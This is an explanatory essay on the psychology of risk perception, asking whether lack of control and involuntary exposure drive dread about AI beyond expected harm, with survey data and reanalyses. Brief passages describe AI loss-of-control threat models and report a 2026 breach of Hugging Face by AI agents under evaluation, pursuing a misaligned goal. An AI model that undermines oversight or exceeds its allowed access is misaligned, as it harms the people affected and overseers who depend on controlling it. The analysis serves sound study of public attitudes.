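# Loss of human control and involuntary exposure as drivers of dread about AI

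## What the claim is and how it can be tested

Risk perception is a field of psychology that studies how people judge dangers and why their judgements often differ from the statistics on deaths and injuries. Researchers typically give people a list of hazards, such as nuclear power, smoking and surgery, and ask them to rate how risky, new and deadly each one is, and how well a careful person could avoid the harm. Since the 1960s, their work has suggested that people tolerate a risk less readily when someone else imposes it on them. AI seems likely to provoke the same reaction, because few people choose whether an employer, a hospital or a government uses it, and fewer still can steer or stop it. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), an analysis of a large US survey, describes AI as typically novel and perceived as hard to control.

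The claim is that lack of control and lack of choice raise concern about AI by more than the expected harm explains. This is stronger than the unsurprising observation that people worry about AI and also feel they have little say over it. If the claim is true, then among people who expect the same harm, those who feel they have less control or choice should still be more concerned. If they aren't, then people who feel powerless about AI are worried because they think it is dangerous, and the powerlessness is just one of their reasons for thinking so. The difference matters in practice because a good safety record would reassure someone who fears only the harm, but would do much less for someone who objects to having no say.

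### Expected harm, control and choice

Expected harm is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its size, summed over the possible outcomes. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and sizes h₁, h₂ and so on, then

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

A technology that is certain to kill ten people every year has the same expected harm as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 10,000. Kasperson et al. (1988) pointed out that the technical concept of risk assumes society should be indifferent between the two. They added that most people have a wider idea of risk, in which it also matters whether the exposure is voluntary, whether they can personally influence the danger, how familiar it is and whether it could be catastrophic.

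Two hypothetical types of heater illustrate the claim fairly cleanly. The first is portable and has 100,000 owners, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in a fire it starts. The owners chose to buy it, and they can unplug it or keep it away from the curtains. The second is built into the walls of 100,000 tenants' homes. Their landlords installed it without asking them, and the tenants cannot switch it off or remove it. Each type kills ten people in an average year, one at a time, so neither is more catastrophic. Someone who cares only about expected harm should be equally concerned about both, whereas the claim predicts more concern about the one in the wall.

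Even this pair does not fully isolate a dislike of powerlessness. Ten deaths a year is an average over all owners, and a careful owner can reduce her own risk well below it, which a careful tenant cannot do. The portable heater is therefore safer for the careful owner, and she could prefer it for that reason alone. She may also overrate her own care, because feeling in control can lead people to underestimate a risk, according to *Spillover Effects of Loss of Control on Risky Decision-Making*, a psychological study of how losing control in one area affects decisions in another.

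The heaters also differ in both perceived controllability and voluntariness. Perceived controllability is how far people believe that they, or someone acting for them, can prevent or limit the harm. Voluntariness is how far people chose to be exposed to the risk. With AI, exposure is involuntary when people are subject to a system they did not choose and have no practical way to refuse.

Studies measure control in different ways. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated a 1978 rating study with 75 Americans recruited online. They asked how far a person could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence", which excludes protection by others, such as pilots or inspectors. *The effects of subjective loss of control on risk-taking behavior* uses a broader definition, the belief that one can predict or influence events, so believing that one can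 predict them is enough.

Across the 30 activities and technologies in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, risks that seemed more voluntary also tended to seem more controllable, with a correlation of 0.80 in absolute value. But the two ratings can differ, as when an airline passenger chooses to fly but cannot steer the plane. On a seven-point scale where 1 means voluntary, commercial aviation and motor vehicles scored nearly the same, at 2.88 and 3.04. On the control scale, where 1 means uncontrollable, aviation scored 2.68 and motor vehicles 4.41. The opposite combination is easy to find with AI. An employee whose firm requires a chatbot has no choice about using it, but may still be free to check and discard every answer.

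Researchers use "dread" to mean two things. One is a single rating. Fox-Glassman and Weber asked whether people have learned to live with a risk and can think about it reasonably calmly, or have great dread of it "on the level of a gut reaction". The other is a composite produced by factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that rise and fall together into a few underlying dimensions. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, the dread factor combined gut dread with catastrophic potential and lack of control and, a little less strongly, with involuntariness and deadliness. Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, found the same factor with an updated list of hazards that included fake news, though it appeared clearly only in average ratings and modestly in individuals' ratings.

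If "dread" means the composite score, which includes lack of control, then "lack of control drives dread" is partly true by definition. A fair test needs an outcome that researchers measure separately from control, such as gut dread alone, a rating of concern, or the level of safety that people demand. Opinion polls also measure worry separately from control, but ordinary worry is a cruder measure, and the percentage of adults who say they are worried is not a dread score.

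### Whose control

"Control" over AI can mean at least four things. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency. A patient has personal control if she can correct the data about her or insist that a nurse assess her. The nurse has operator control if he can override the ranking, as does a manager if she can switch the system off. Voters have democratic control if they can decide, through a parliament or a health authority, whether hospitals may use such systems and on what terms. The fourth kind is humanity's control over advanced AI, meaning whether anyone could direct or stop systems far more capable than this one.

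A person can have one kind of control without the others. An override button lets a nurse overrule the system but gives the patient no control over it. If a referendum approves the system, a patient who voted against it may have neither control over it nor a choice about whether it is used on her. People who tell a pollster that they want more control over AI might mean an off switch or a law, and evidence that they want one is poor evidence that they want the other.

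The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines humanity's loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report concentrates on active loss of control, in which the systems themselves undermine human oversight. It distinguishes this from passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their control wears away. Experts disagree widely about the likelihood. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems, as of February, posed no immediate risk of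 this kind.

That assessment quickly became dated. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN-mandated body of 40 experts, examined the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), dated 21 September. It found that three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel defines loss of control more broadly, as a situation in which people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts autonomously. Recovery need not be nearly impossible, so an episode that people manage to end could still qualify. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control,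 but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

AI autonomy is the degree to which a system decides what to do and acts without human direction or approval. It differs from loss of human control, because a highly autonomous system may still stop as soon as someone tells it to.

### The rival reading

People may reasonably treat lack of control as a sign that harm is likelier or larger. A fault that someone can stop usually does less damage than one that nobody can stop, and a product that people are free to refuse has to be safe enough to keep its customers. If so, lack of control would raise concern only by raising expected harm, and there would be no additional concern to explain. Lack of control could also raise concern both directly and through expected harm, and the question would then be how much each contributes.

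The close link between perceived control and perceived risk is part of the case for the rival reading. *Spillover Effects of Loss of Control on Risky Decision-Making* reports a strong negative association between the two, and notes that some researchers treat perceived control as an indicator of perceived risk. If those researchers are right, a survey that finds more worry among people who feel powerless has measured the same attitude twice.

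*Rating the Risks*, an early study of laypeople and experts, shows how easily a difference in expected harm can be mistaken for an effect of something else, such as feelings about control. It found that experts' risk ratings closely followed the annual number of deaths from each activity, while laypeople's followed it only moderately. Disaster potential explained much or all of this gap for nuclear power, though it played only a small part for most of the other activities. When asked how many deaths nuclear power would cause in a disastrous year, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. An official reactor study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. To hold expected harm constant, a study therefore has to use people's own estimates rather than the official figure.

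Causation can also run the other way, from perceived risk to a weaker sense of control. *How Does COVID-19 Risk Perception Affect Sense of Control?* reports an experiment in which participants led to see the disease as riskier then felt less in control than a comparison group, with average scores of 5.02 and 5.44. Worry about AI could likewise make people feel powerless, even when the powerlessness seems to be causing the worry.

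Loss of control may increase dread only because people expect it to cause more harm, and this explanation is hardest to rule out when the stakes are highest. Bengio and colleagues include the near-impossibility of recovery in their definition of loss of control, and a disaster is worse if nobody can reverse it. People who hear that an AI system can't be brought back under control would therefore reasonably raise their estimate of the harm. Similarly, a newspaper reader who grew more worried after the Hugging Face breach may simply have learned something about the danger.

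### Three tests

The most direct test is an equal-harm comparison, which holds expected harm constant and varies only control, choice, or whether a human or a machine acts. Some research on algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human's judgement even when an algorithm's is at least as good, takes this form. In the heater case, researchers could tell every participant that the wall heater kills 1 user in 10,000 a year, and tell a random half that it has an off switch. If the group without the switch were more concerned, that would support the claim.

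Changing one detail of a scenario can also change what participants assume about details the text keeps the same. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed that people who learn one fact about an imaginary case revise their beliefs about other facts. When a scenario calls a country a democracy, for instance, readers change their guess about where it is. A reader who learns that an AI system acts without human approval may similarly infer that it is more powerful, or that its owners are reckless. Dafoe and colleagues found that asking people to consider a scenario in the abstract did not help. Spelling out background details helped only with those details and others closely related to them. Scenarios in which chance decides who gets the feature being studied worked better, though they have problems of their own. Researchers showed any awareness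 of the problem in only 14 per cent of the scenario-based survey experiments reviewed. The simplest precaution is to ask both groups afterwards how likely and how bad they think the harm is, and check whether their answers match.

Where no experiment is available, researchers can turn to regression, a method that estimates how far each of several factors predicts an outcome while the others stay fixed. The model is roughly

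concern = a + b × perceived harm + c × perceived control + error

and the claim predicts that c stays clearly negative once perceived harm is in the equation. If control works only through expected harm, c should shrink towards zero. A surviving c is weaker evidence than it looks, however. If the survey asked how likely the harm is and forgot to ask how large, perceived control can stand in for the missing part.

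The coefficient can also be unreliable when predictors overlap. Fox-Glassman and Weber put nine characteristics of risk into one regression and found that each one-point increase in controllability went with a 14.7-point rise in perceived risk, on scores that ran from 17 to 77. This is probably because nine overlapping scales and only 30 activities make the individual coefficients unstable, rather than because control makes activities seem riskier. They warn that relationships that look substantial in simple correlations can disappear in the regression, and vice versa.

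A third kind of evidence comes from cases where people find an AI system more useful but also feel less in control of it. When Sokolowska and Rey had 382 people rate the risks and benefits of 24 activities, individuals who saw more benefit in an activity tended very strongly to see less risk in it. If the feeling of lost control were merely part of a low opinion of AI, it should likewise fade as a system comes to seem more useful. If it grows instead, general dislike cannot explain it. The feeling might still reflect perceived danger, since a more capable system might be both more useful and more dangerous. Testing this requires people to rate harm separately.

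Studies of all these kinds usually report the size of an effect in one of two ways. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the COVID-19 experiment's drop in felt control, at 0.43, was close to medium. R², the share of variance explained, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in an outcome the predictors account for. Fox-Glassman and Weber's nine scales reached 0.82, but they were used to predict average ratings of activities. Averaging hides disagreement between people, so a much lower R² in a study of individuals doesn't mean the predictors have failed.

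## Control and choice in risk research before AI

### Inferring tolerance from death rates

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr quantified how much more readily people tolerate a chosen risk than an imposed one. He used accident statistics to estimate how safe a technology must be before society accepts it. He assumed that society had already reached acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial and error. If so, comparing the death toll of a long-established activity with its benefits shows how much risk people will accept for a given benefit. Researchers call this the method of revealed preferences.

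Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and the yearly benefit per person for a handful of activities, and plotted one against the other. He drew one curve through the activities he classed as voluntary and another through those he classed as involuntary. As Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, recount, both curves seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, and they lay about three orders of magnitude apart. Roughly,

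accepted risk = k × benefit³

with k about 1,000 times larger for voluntary activities. On this reckoning the public will accept about 1,000 times as much risk from skiing as from food preservatives if both bring the same benefit, an example that comes from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*.

Otway and Cohen refitted the curves to Starr's data. For voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8, instead of 3. The involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary, and the remaining three gave roughly a sixth power. Curves with such different slopes cross, so the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks depends on the level of benefit and disappears where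 the curves meet.

The dollar values were just as fragile. Starr estimated that electric power benefited each American by about $1,000 a year, based on the national income that might be lost without it. Otway and Cohen noted that the total output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries came to only about $100 per person. They did not say which figure was right. Under a cubic law, a tenfold cut in the benefit cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, so a point that had been 1,000 times below the voluntary curve would then fall on it.

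Starr also had to decide which activities were voluntary. He put driving and flying on the involuntary curve, but the Americans Fox-Glassman and Weber surveyed in 2013 placed both nearer the voluntary end of the scale.

The inference would have been unsound even with better figures. Accident records show how many people died, but people decide according to how dangerous they think an activity is, often with poor information. Otway and Cohen raised this objection against the whole method, and it is especially serious for involuntary risks. A skier who keeps skiing has arguably accepted the danger, but a family that cannot refuse the power station next door has not, and a low death rate there may reflect engineering standards or liability law more than the family's preferences. Starr acknowledged that authorities and dogma can disturb public acceptance of involuntary risks. He also hedged his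 numbers, and Otway and Cohen were partly complaining about readers who had turned those numbers into "quasi-laws". Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the possibility of avoiding exposure play an important part in what people accept.

### Asking people directly

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs doubted Starr's assumptions, so they put the question to people directly. Their 1978 paper, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, introduced the rating method that Slovic and colleagues call the psychometric paradigm. Oregon members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, pesticides, handguns, smoking, surgery, bicycles and vaccinations.

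Fox-Glassman and Weber describe the procedure in detail because they copied it. Some participants judged only the risk of dying from each activity, and others judged only its benefits to society. Each person ranked the 30 items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest relative to it, so a risk score of 20 meant twice as risky as the least risky item. All participants then said whether the present risk of each activity was acceptable. If they thought it was too high, they said how many times safer the activity would have to be, and if they thought it was lower than necessary, how many times riskier it could become. Finally, they rated each activity on nine seven-point scales: choice, control, delay, familiarity, how well science understood the risk, how well the people exposed understood it, catastrophic potential, gut-level dread and how likely a mishap was to kill.

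Many of these scales overlap, so Fischhoff and colleagues ran a factor analysis. They averaged the ratings to give each hazard one score per scale, then correlated every pair of scales across the 30 hazards. The first factor is the weighted combination of scales that accounts for the most variation among hazards. The second is the combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation. A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor, and the squared loading is the share of the scale's variation that the factor accounts for.

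Fischhoff and colleagues found that two factors, which they called technological risk and severity, were enough to summarize the scales. Later papers renamed the factors unknown risk and dread risk. The table gives the loadings from 1978 and from Fox-Glassman and Weber's repeat in 2013. Each row is named after the high end of its scale, so a positive loading in the first row means that involuntary hazards score higher on the factor.

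| Scale (high end) | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Old and familiar | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
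| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded at gut level | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal when it goes wrong | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

In the founding study, choice and control had little to do with the factor now called dread. Both belonged to unknown risk, a very broad factor that accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, against 21 per cent for dread. This factor covered nearly all the ways in which a pesticide's risks differ from a bicycle's: they are newer, less well understood, harder to avoid through one's own skill and less a matter of choice.

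The view that people dread uncontrollable and involuntary hazards comes from later studies with more hazards and more scales. Slovic's 1987 *Science* article, *Perception of Risk*, made it famous. Slovic and colleagues present an 18-scale version in which the dread factor combines eleven characteristics. These include gut dread, lack of control, lack of choice, global catastrophe, fatal consequences, unfairness, danger to future generations and difficulty in reducing the risk. The factor predicts laypeople's attitudes well. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier they thought the hazard was, the more they wanted its risk reduced and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

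In the 1980s, Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, turned this kind of finding into practical advice with the slogan that risk equals hazard plus outrage. Hazard is roughly expected harm, and outrage covers whatever else upsets people about a risk. Sandman's list of outrage factors includes whether exposure is voluntary, whether the individual or someone else has control, whether the risk is fair and familiar, and whether the responsible organisation is trustworthy and responsive. The slogan is a guide for companies and agencies that face angry communities, but it does not work as an equation because hazard and outrage have no common unit.

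### The replication

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The ranking of the 30 hazards had hardly changed since 1978. The rank correlation between the two studies, which would be 1 if the order were identical, was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. This stability is impressive because safety and news coverage had changed over 35 years, and the sample had shifted from civic activists in one state to paid respondents across the country.

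The factors changed more. Dread now accounted for 37 per cent of the variation, up from 21, while unknown risk fell from 59 to 47. Controllability moved almost entirely to dread, and involuntariness split evenly between the two. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that growing knowledge of the hazards weakened the unknown factor and that 24-hour news may have strengthened dread. They caution that both samples are too small for a quantitative comparison of the factors.

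It would be easy to conclude that people had come to dread uncontrollable hazards more than they used to. The loadings suggest otherwise. If two factors capture most of the variation, the correlation between two scales is approximately the product of their loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second. For controllability and gut dread in 1978 this gives

(−0.83 × 0.67) + (−0.24 × 0.60) ≈ −0.70

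and the correlation that Fox-Glassman and Weber measured in 2013 was also −0.70. People dreaded the uncontrollable hazards about as much in 1978, but the analysis filed both scales mostly under a factor with a different name. For involuntariness the same sum gives about 0.61 in 1978, compared with a measured 0.39 in 2013, so its link with dread may even have weakened.

### Control, choice or catastrophe?

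None of this establishes that lack of control or choice causes the dread, because uncontrollable and involuntary hazards tend to be alarming in other ways too. Slovic and colleagues suspected this by 1980. According to *Facts and Fears* (2009), a blog post summarising their study of that name, people may demand stricter standards for involuntary hazards because those hazards could often be catastrophic, not because they are involuntary. According to the same post, the level of risk people found acceptable was more closely related to perceived benefit than to voluntariness.

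Some of the 2013 ratings fit this suspicion. Respondents saw commercial aviation as fairly voluntary but highly catastrophic, and gave it 4.49 out of 7 for gut dread. They saw food preservatives as less voluntary but not very catastrophic, and gave them 2.44.

Surgery is harder to explain that way, because it kills one patient at a time, yet only nuclear power scored higher on gut dread. People rated surgery and motor vehicles about equally likely to be fatal when something goes wrong (4.65 against 4.68). They rated surgery slightly less risky overall (45 against 50) and much less catastrophic (2.28 against 4.10), but they also rated it far less controllable (2.71 against 4.41) and dreaded it far more (4.58 against 2.56). This suggests that lack of control may add to dread, though a single operation is much more dangerous than a single drive, and people have reasons to dread surgery that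 are unrelated to control, such as pain.

Fox-Glassman and Weber's correlations allow a rough check across all 30 hazards. A partial correlation measures how closely two ratings go together after removing whatever each shares with a third. For ratings x and y with z held fixed, it is

(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

where r_xy is the ordinary correlation between x and y. Repeating the step holds further ratings fixed. Applied to the published figures, it gives the following.

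| Held fixed | Controllability and gut dread | Involuntariness and gut dread |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.70 | 0.39 |
| Catastrophic potential | −0.48 | 0.18 |
| Catastrophic potential and deadliness | −0.68 | 0.54 |
| Both of these, and the other of control and choice | about −0.5 | about 0 |

Catastrophic potential alone accounts for about half of the modest link between involuntariness and dread. Holding deadliness fixed as well restores the link, probably because chosen activities such as mountain climbing and motorcycling are often deadly, which hides the difference that choice makes. Once controllability is also held fixed, involuntariness adds practically nothing, while controllability keeps a sizeable link to dread. In these data, then, people seem to dread involuntary hazards mostly because they cannot control them. The last row could easily look different in another sample, because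 there are only 30 hazards and the ratings of control and choice overlap heavily. The calculation also does not hold expected harm constant, because deadliness here means the chance that a mishap kills and leaves out how often mishaps happen.

Unlike dread, perceived risk had little relation to control or choice. Slovic and colleagues correlated the average risk ratings of 95 laypeople with the nine scales and found 0.68 for dread and 0.71 for deadliness, but only −0.05 for voluntariness and −0.07 for controllability. *Rating the Risks* likewise reports that, without ratings of control or choice, ratings of dread and lethality and people's estimates of deaths in a normal and a disastrous year predicted the risk judgements of two lay groups almost perfectly.

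Gregory and Mendelsohn reanalysed an early data set collected by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff and found that perceived risk rose with expected mortality but dread did not. They add that people rating risk seem to subtract the benefits they personally receive, even when asked only about harm.

This gives the claim about control limited support. If lack of control mattered only because it made people expect more harm, the uncontrollable hazards should also have seemed the riskiest, and on average they did not. But the list includes handguns, smoking and other hazards that people think they can control and that kill many people. Including these could hide a real tendency to expect more harm from uncontrollable hazards.

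When Fox-Glassman and Weber put all nine scales into one regression, perceived risk rose by 10.2 points for each step up the involuntariness scale, with catastrophic potential held fixed. The same regression made controllable hazards look riskier, so its individual coefficients deserve little trust. Perceived benefit also rose with involuntariness, by 15.6 points a step. They suggest that society is more likely to impose a technology on its members when it is very useful, as with electric power. If benefits make people more tolerant of risk, as Starr believed, they could offset some of the objection to having no choice, and a simple comparison of voluntary and involuntary hazards would understate that objection. Fairness was not among the nine scales, so neither this regression nor the partial correlations can separate a dislike of having no choice from a dislike of bearing risks for someone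 else's benefit.

The question about acceptable risk should have been the closest to Starr's, since it asked people how much safer each activity had to be. The 2013 answers did not follow his pattern. People who had judged the risks first wanted skiing, the most voluntary activity on the list, to be 12.1 times safer, but would have let pesticides, the second most involuntary, become somewhat riskier. The same people ranked handguns as the riskiest item yet asked for almost no reduction in their risk, which suggests that the question did not work very well. Pilot participants had also found the question taxing. In 1978, people had wanted larger reductions for the hazards they thought riskier, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups, but by 2013 that relationship had disappeared.

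### Accidents as warnings

Another study by Slovic and colleagues may help explain why loss of control alarms people. They asked 21 women to judge ten hypothetical accidents. Five were familiar, such as a bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people. The other five suggested that something was wrong with the system, such as a partial meltdown that kills one worker at a nuclear reactor, or a steering failure in a new car model that kills three people. The number of deaths determined how much suffering the women thought an accident had caused, but it was unrelated to how worried they would be or how much effort they thought society should put into preventing another. Those answers depended on how much the accident revealed about the danger. The women were most worried by accidents that suggested safety controls had broken down and more such accidents would follow.

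In a second study, 78 students rated accidents involving 30 hazards on two questions. The first was how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of similar or worse ones. The second was how serious an accident would be if deaths and other damage were the same for every hazard. The two ratings correlated at 0.94. The warning rating also correlated with the hazard's scores on the dread factor (0.58) and the unknown factor (0.71), and its multiple correlation with both factors was 0.92.

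The second study held deaths constant, so it comes close to an equal-harm comparison, and its result favours the rival reading. The students seem to have treated an accident with a poorly understood technology as worse because they took it as a sign that more deaths might follow. This is still a concern about expected harm, but over a longer period than the accident itself. Slovic and colleagues' real-life example is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It killed nobody immediately, and they expected few if any later cancer deaths. But it suggested that the industry did not understand reactors well enough to control them, and the stricter regulation and higher construction costs that followed far outweighed the direct damage.

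### What averages hide

Nearly all these results come from comparing the average ratings of different hazards. They show that the hazards most people dread tend to be those most people think are uncontrollable. It doesn't follow that someone who feels unable to control nuclear power dreads it more than a neighbour who feels protected, and the claim about AI partly concerns such differences between people.

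Slovic and colleagues tested this by returning to the answers of their 95 laypeople. For each of the 30 hazards, they checked whether people who rated it as less voluntary or less controllable also rated it as riskier. The correlations averaged only −0.08 for voluntariness and −0.09 for controllability. Pesticides were the only hazard for which either correlation exceeded 0.30 in size, and people who thought exposure to them was less voluntary tended to rate them as riskier (−0.32). Even for dread, the correlation with perceived risk fell from 0.68 across hazards to an average of 0.19 across people.

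The correlations were likely to be weak for technical reasons. Careless answers average out across 95 people but not in one person's ratings, and some people avoid the ends of a scale while others use them freely. If everybody agrees that a hazard is uncontrollable, controllability cannot explain why they disagree about its risk. Gardner and colleagues avoided this last problem in 1982 by recruiting 367 people who were likely to disagree about nuclear power, including environmental campaigners, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Slovic and colleagues report that many of the patterns found in comparisons of hazards then appeared in comparisons of individuals too.

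Participants in the replication also disagreed considerably. Fox-Glassman and Weber measured how similarly they ordered the hazards on each scale, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. Controllability had the least agreement of the nine scales, at 0.24, while scientific knowledge reached 0.76. An average rating of control therefore can't show how much people disagree about which hazards a careful person can avoid.

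### Too few dimensions, or the wrong ones

Researchers choose the scales in these studies, so a factor analysis can only find dimensions in what they asked about. According to Slovic and colleagues, nobody mentioned future generations when Earle and Lindell asked open-ended questions about industrial facilities. But people do show concern for future generations when a questionnaire raises the subject. They may likewise show more concern about control and choice when asked about them.

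Studies using other methods have mapped risk perception differently. Johnson and Tversky had people rate 18 hazards, including diseases and natural disasters, and found factors much like the usual ones. But when people directly judged how similar the hazards were, the structure was different. For example, they grouped homicide with war and terrorism, though its ratings on the standard scales were very different. Tiemann and Tiemann analysed individuals and found four types of people: those who attended mainly to benefits, those who attended mainly to risks, those who saw the two rising together, and those who saw one fall as the other rose. Several studies found a third factor, the number of people exposed. Slovic and colleagues concluded that there is "no universal cognitive map" of risk. Sokolowska and Rey's finding that the dread factor is much weaker in individuals' ratings than in averages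 supports this conclusion.

In *Dispute and Morality in the Perception of Societal Risks* (2017), Bassarak, Pfister and Böhm proposed adding morality, along with scientific and public dispute about a risk, to the dimensions of risk perception. The effect of either could be mistaken for an effect of choice or control. For example, someone who objects to a landlord's fire-prone heater may think the landlord has wronged the tenants, and would still think so if the tenants could turn the heater off. *The Subtle Vices Behind Environmental Values* (1997), a law article, discusses how concerns about voluntariness and catastrophic potential may reflect the public's values, which it distinguishes from scientific estimates of probability. On that view, a person who minds an imposed risk more than a chosen one has not necessarily miscalculated.

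Douglas and Wildavsky argued that psychometric research focuses on individual thinking and neglects the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. Otway and Thomas argued in 1982 that disputes about risk are really about whether the institutions making the decisions are legitimate and distribute hazards and benefits fairly. If they were right, the standard scale measures the wrong kind of control, because it covers whether a person could avoid death by skill or diligence but not whether they have a say in whether a power station gets built.

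Slovic and colleagues proposed an experimental method to separate characteristics that go together in real hazards. Researchers would invent hazards and describe each by its catastrophic potential, benefits and other characteristics, choosing the descriptions so that no two characteristics were correlated across the set. Participants would judge every hazard, and the researchers could then estimate how much each characteristic affected the judgments, even for a single participant. If expected deaths were one of the characteristics, the design would include an equal-harm comparison. Slovic and colleagues warned that some invented combinations might not exist in reality and would be hard to judge. For instance, it is hard to imagine a catastrophe that nobody can refuse but anyone can survive by being careful.

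## How people rate AI scenarios for risk and benefit

Researchers who apply the hazard-rating method to AI usually keep its questions about risk and benefit but leave out those about control and choice. Their studies can't directly test whether lack of control raises concern, but they can show whether people react worst to scenarios in which humans lose control, and whether that reaction is stronger than their risk ratings would explain.

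### Seventy-one possible futures

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people who matched the German population in age, gender, education, employment and region. Each participant judged a random 15 of 71 short statements about AI in ten years' time, ranging from AI being humorous to AI destroying humanity, so about 230 people rated each statement. Participants used six-point scales to rate how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they found it overall, which Brauner and colleagues call its value. The paper reports the results on a scale from −100 to +100, with zero as neutral.

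On average, participants rated the 71 scenarios as slightly likely (12.7), fairly risky (34.7) and neither useful nor useless (−5.2). The average value was −19.7, and only 16 scenarios had a positive value.

Across the scenarios, value fell with risk (a correlation of −0.80) and rose with benefit (0.90). People also rated riskier scenarios as less useful (−0.52), so Brauner and colleagues used regression to separate the effects of risk and benefit. The coefficients were −0.504 for risk and +0.710 for benefit, which means a scenario rated ten points riskier than an equally useful one would be valued about five points lower. Risk and benefit together accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in average value.

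A second version of the regression adds a term for the combination of risk and benefit, which turned out not to be significant. With ratings written as fractions between −1 and 1, it is

value = 0.012 − 0.490 × risk + 0.672 × benefit + 0.138 × risk × benefit

This equation roughly tests the claim about control. If people especially disliked losing control of AI, and did not express this when rating risk or benefit, the value of that scenario should be well below what the equation predicts. The table shows the ten scenarios with the lowest value and the equation's prediction for each.

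| Scenario | Risk | Benefit | Value | Predicted value | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 | −53.0 | 67.7 |
| AI decides about our death | 50.5 | −43.2 | −51.4 | −55.6 | −33.3 |
| AI supervises our private life | 67.1 | −27.6 | −50.6 | −52.8 | 55.6 |
| AI determines warfare | 66.4 | −23.0 | −50.6 | −48.9 | 23.8 |
| AI makes political decisions | 62.8 | −31.3 | −50.2 | −53.3 | −17.0 |
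| AI reduces our need for relationships | 44.5 | −36.7 | −48.6 | −47.5 | −0.1 |
| AI knows everything about me | 60.8 | −22.0 | −47.0 | −45.2 | 43.8 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 | −44.7 | 18.1 |
| AI knows my secrets | 46.0 | −35.4 | −45.7 | −47.4 | 18.2 |
| AI decides on hiring and firing | 58.0 | −29.7 | −45.5 | −49.6 | 24.5 |

Losing control of AI ranked eighth worst of the 71 scenarios on both value and risk. Its value rating was only about one point below what its perceived risk and benefit predicted, so people disliked it about as much as they would any scenario that seemed equally risky and useless. Criminal misuse was rated 13 points below its predicted value, perhaps because people condemn crime as well as fear it.

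Benefit had a larger coefficient than risk. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, reports this as evidence that perceived usefulness shapes people's views of AI more strongly than fear of harm does. That may be right, but "useful" and "positive" are close in meaning, so benefit ratings would track value ratings more closely than risk ratings would, regardless of what people feared.

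### Control, authority and surveillance

Most of the ten worst scenarios do not involve AI escaping human control. Criminals who misuse AI and people who use it to spy on others are controlling it. In four of the ten, AI makes decisions about death, war, politics or jobs, but humans might have given it that authority and might be able to take it back.

The surveillance scenarios are closer to involuntary exposure, because people can rarely refuse surveillance. But lack of choice does not explain the ratings of these scenarios well. Surveillance in public is probably harder to avoid than surveillance of private life, yet participants rated its value much less negatively (−21.9 against −50.6). They also thought it less risky and slightly useful.

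People did not always rate AI autonomy negatively. They were mildly positive about AI that drives cars independently (3.6) and almost neutral about AI that controls food production (−0.4). They were more negative about AI that makes independent decisions affecting people's lives (−28.7) or can recreate itself (−33.9).

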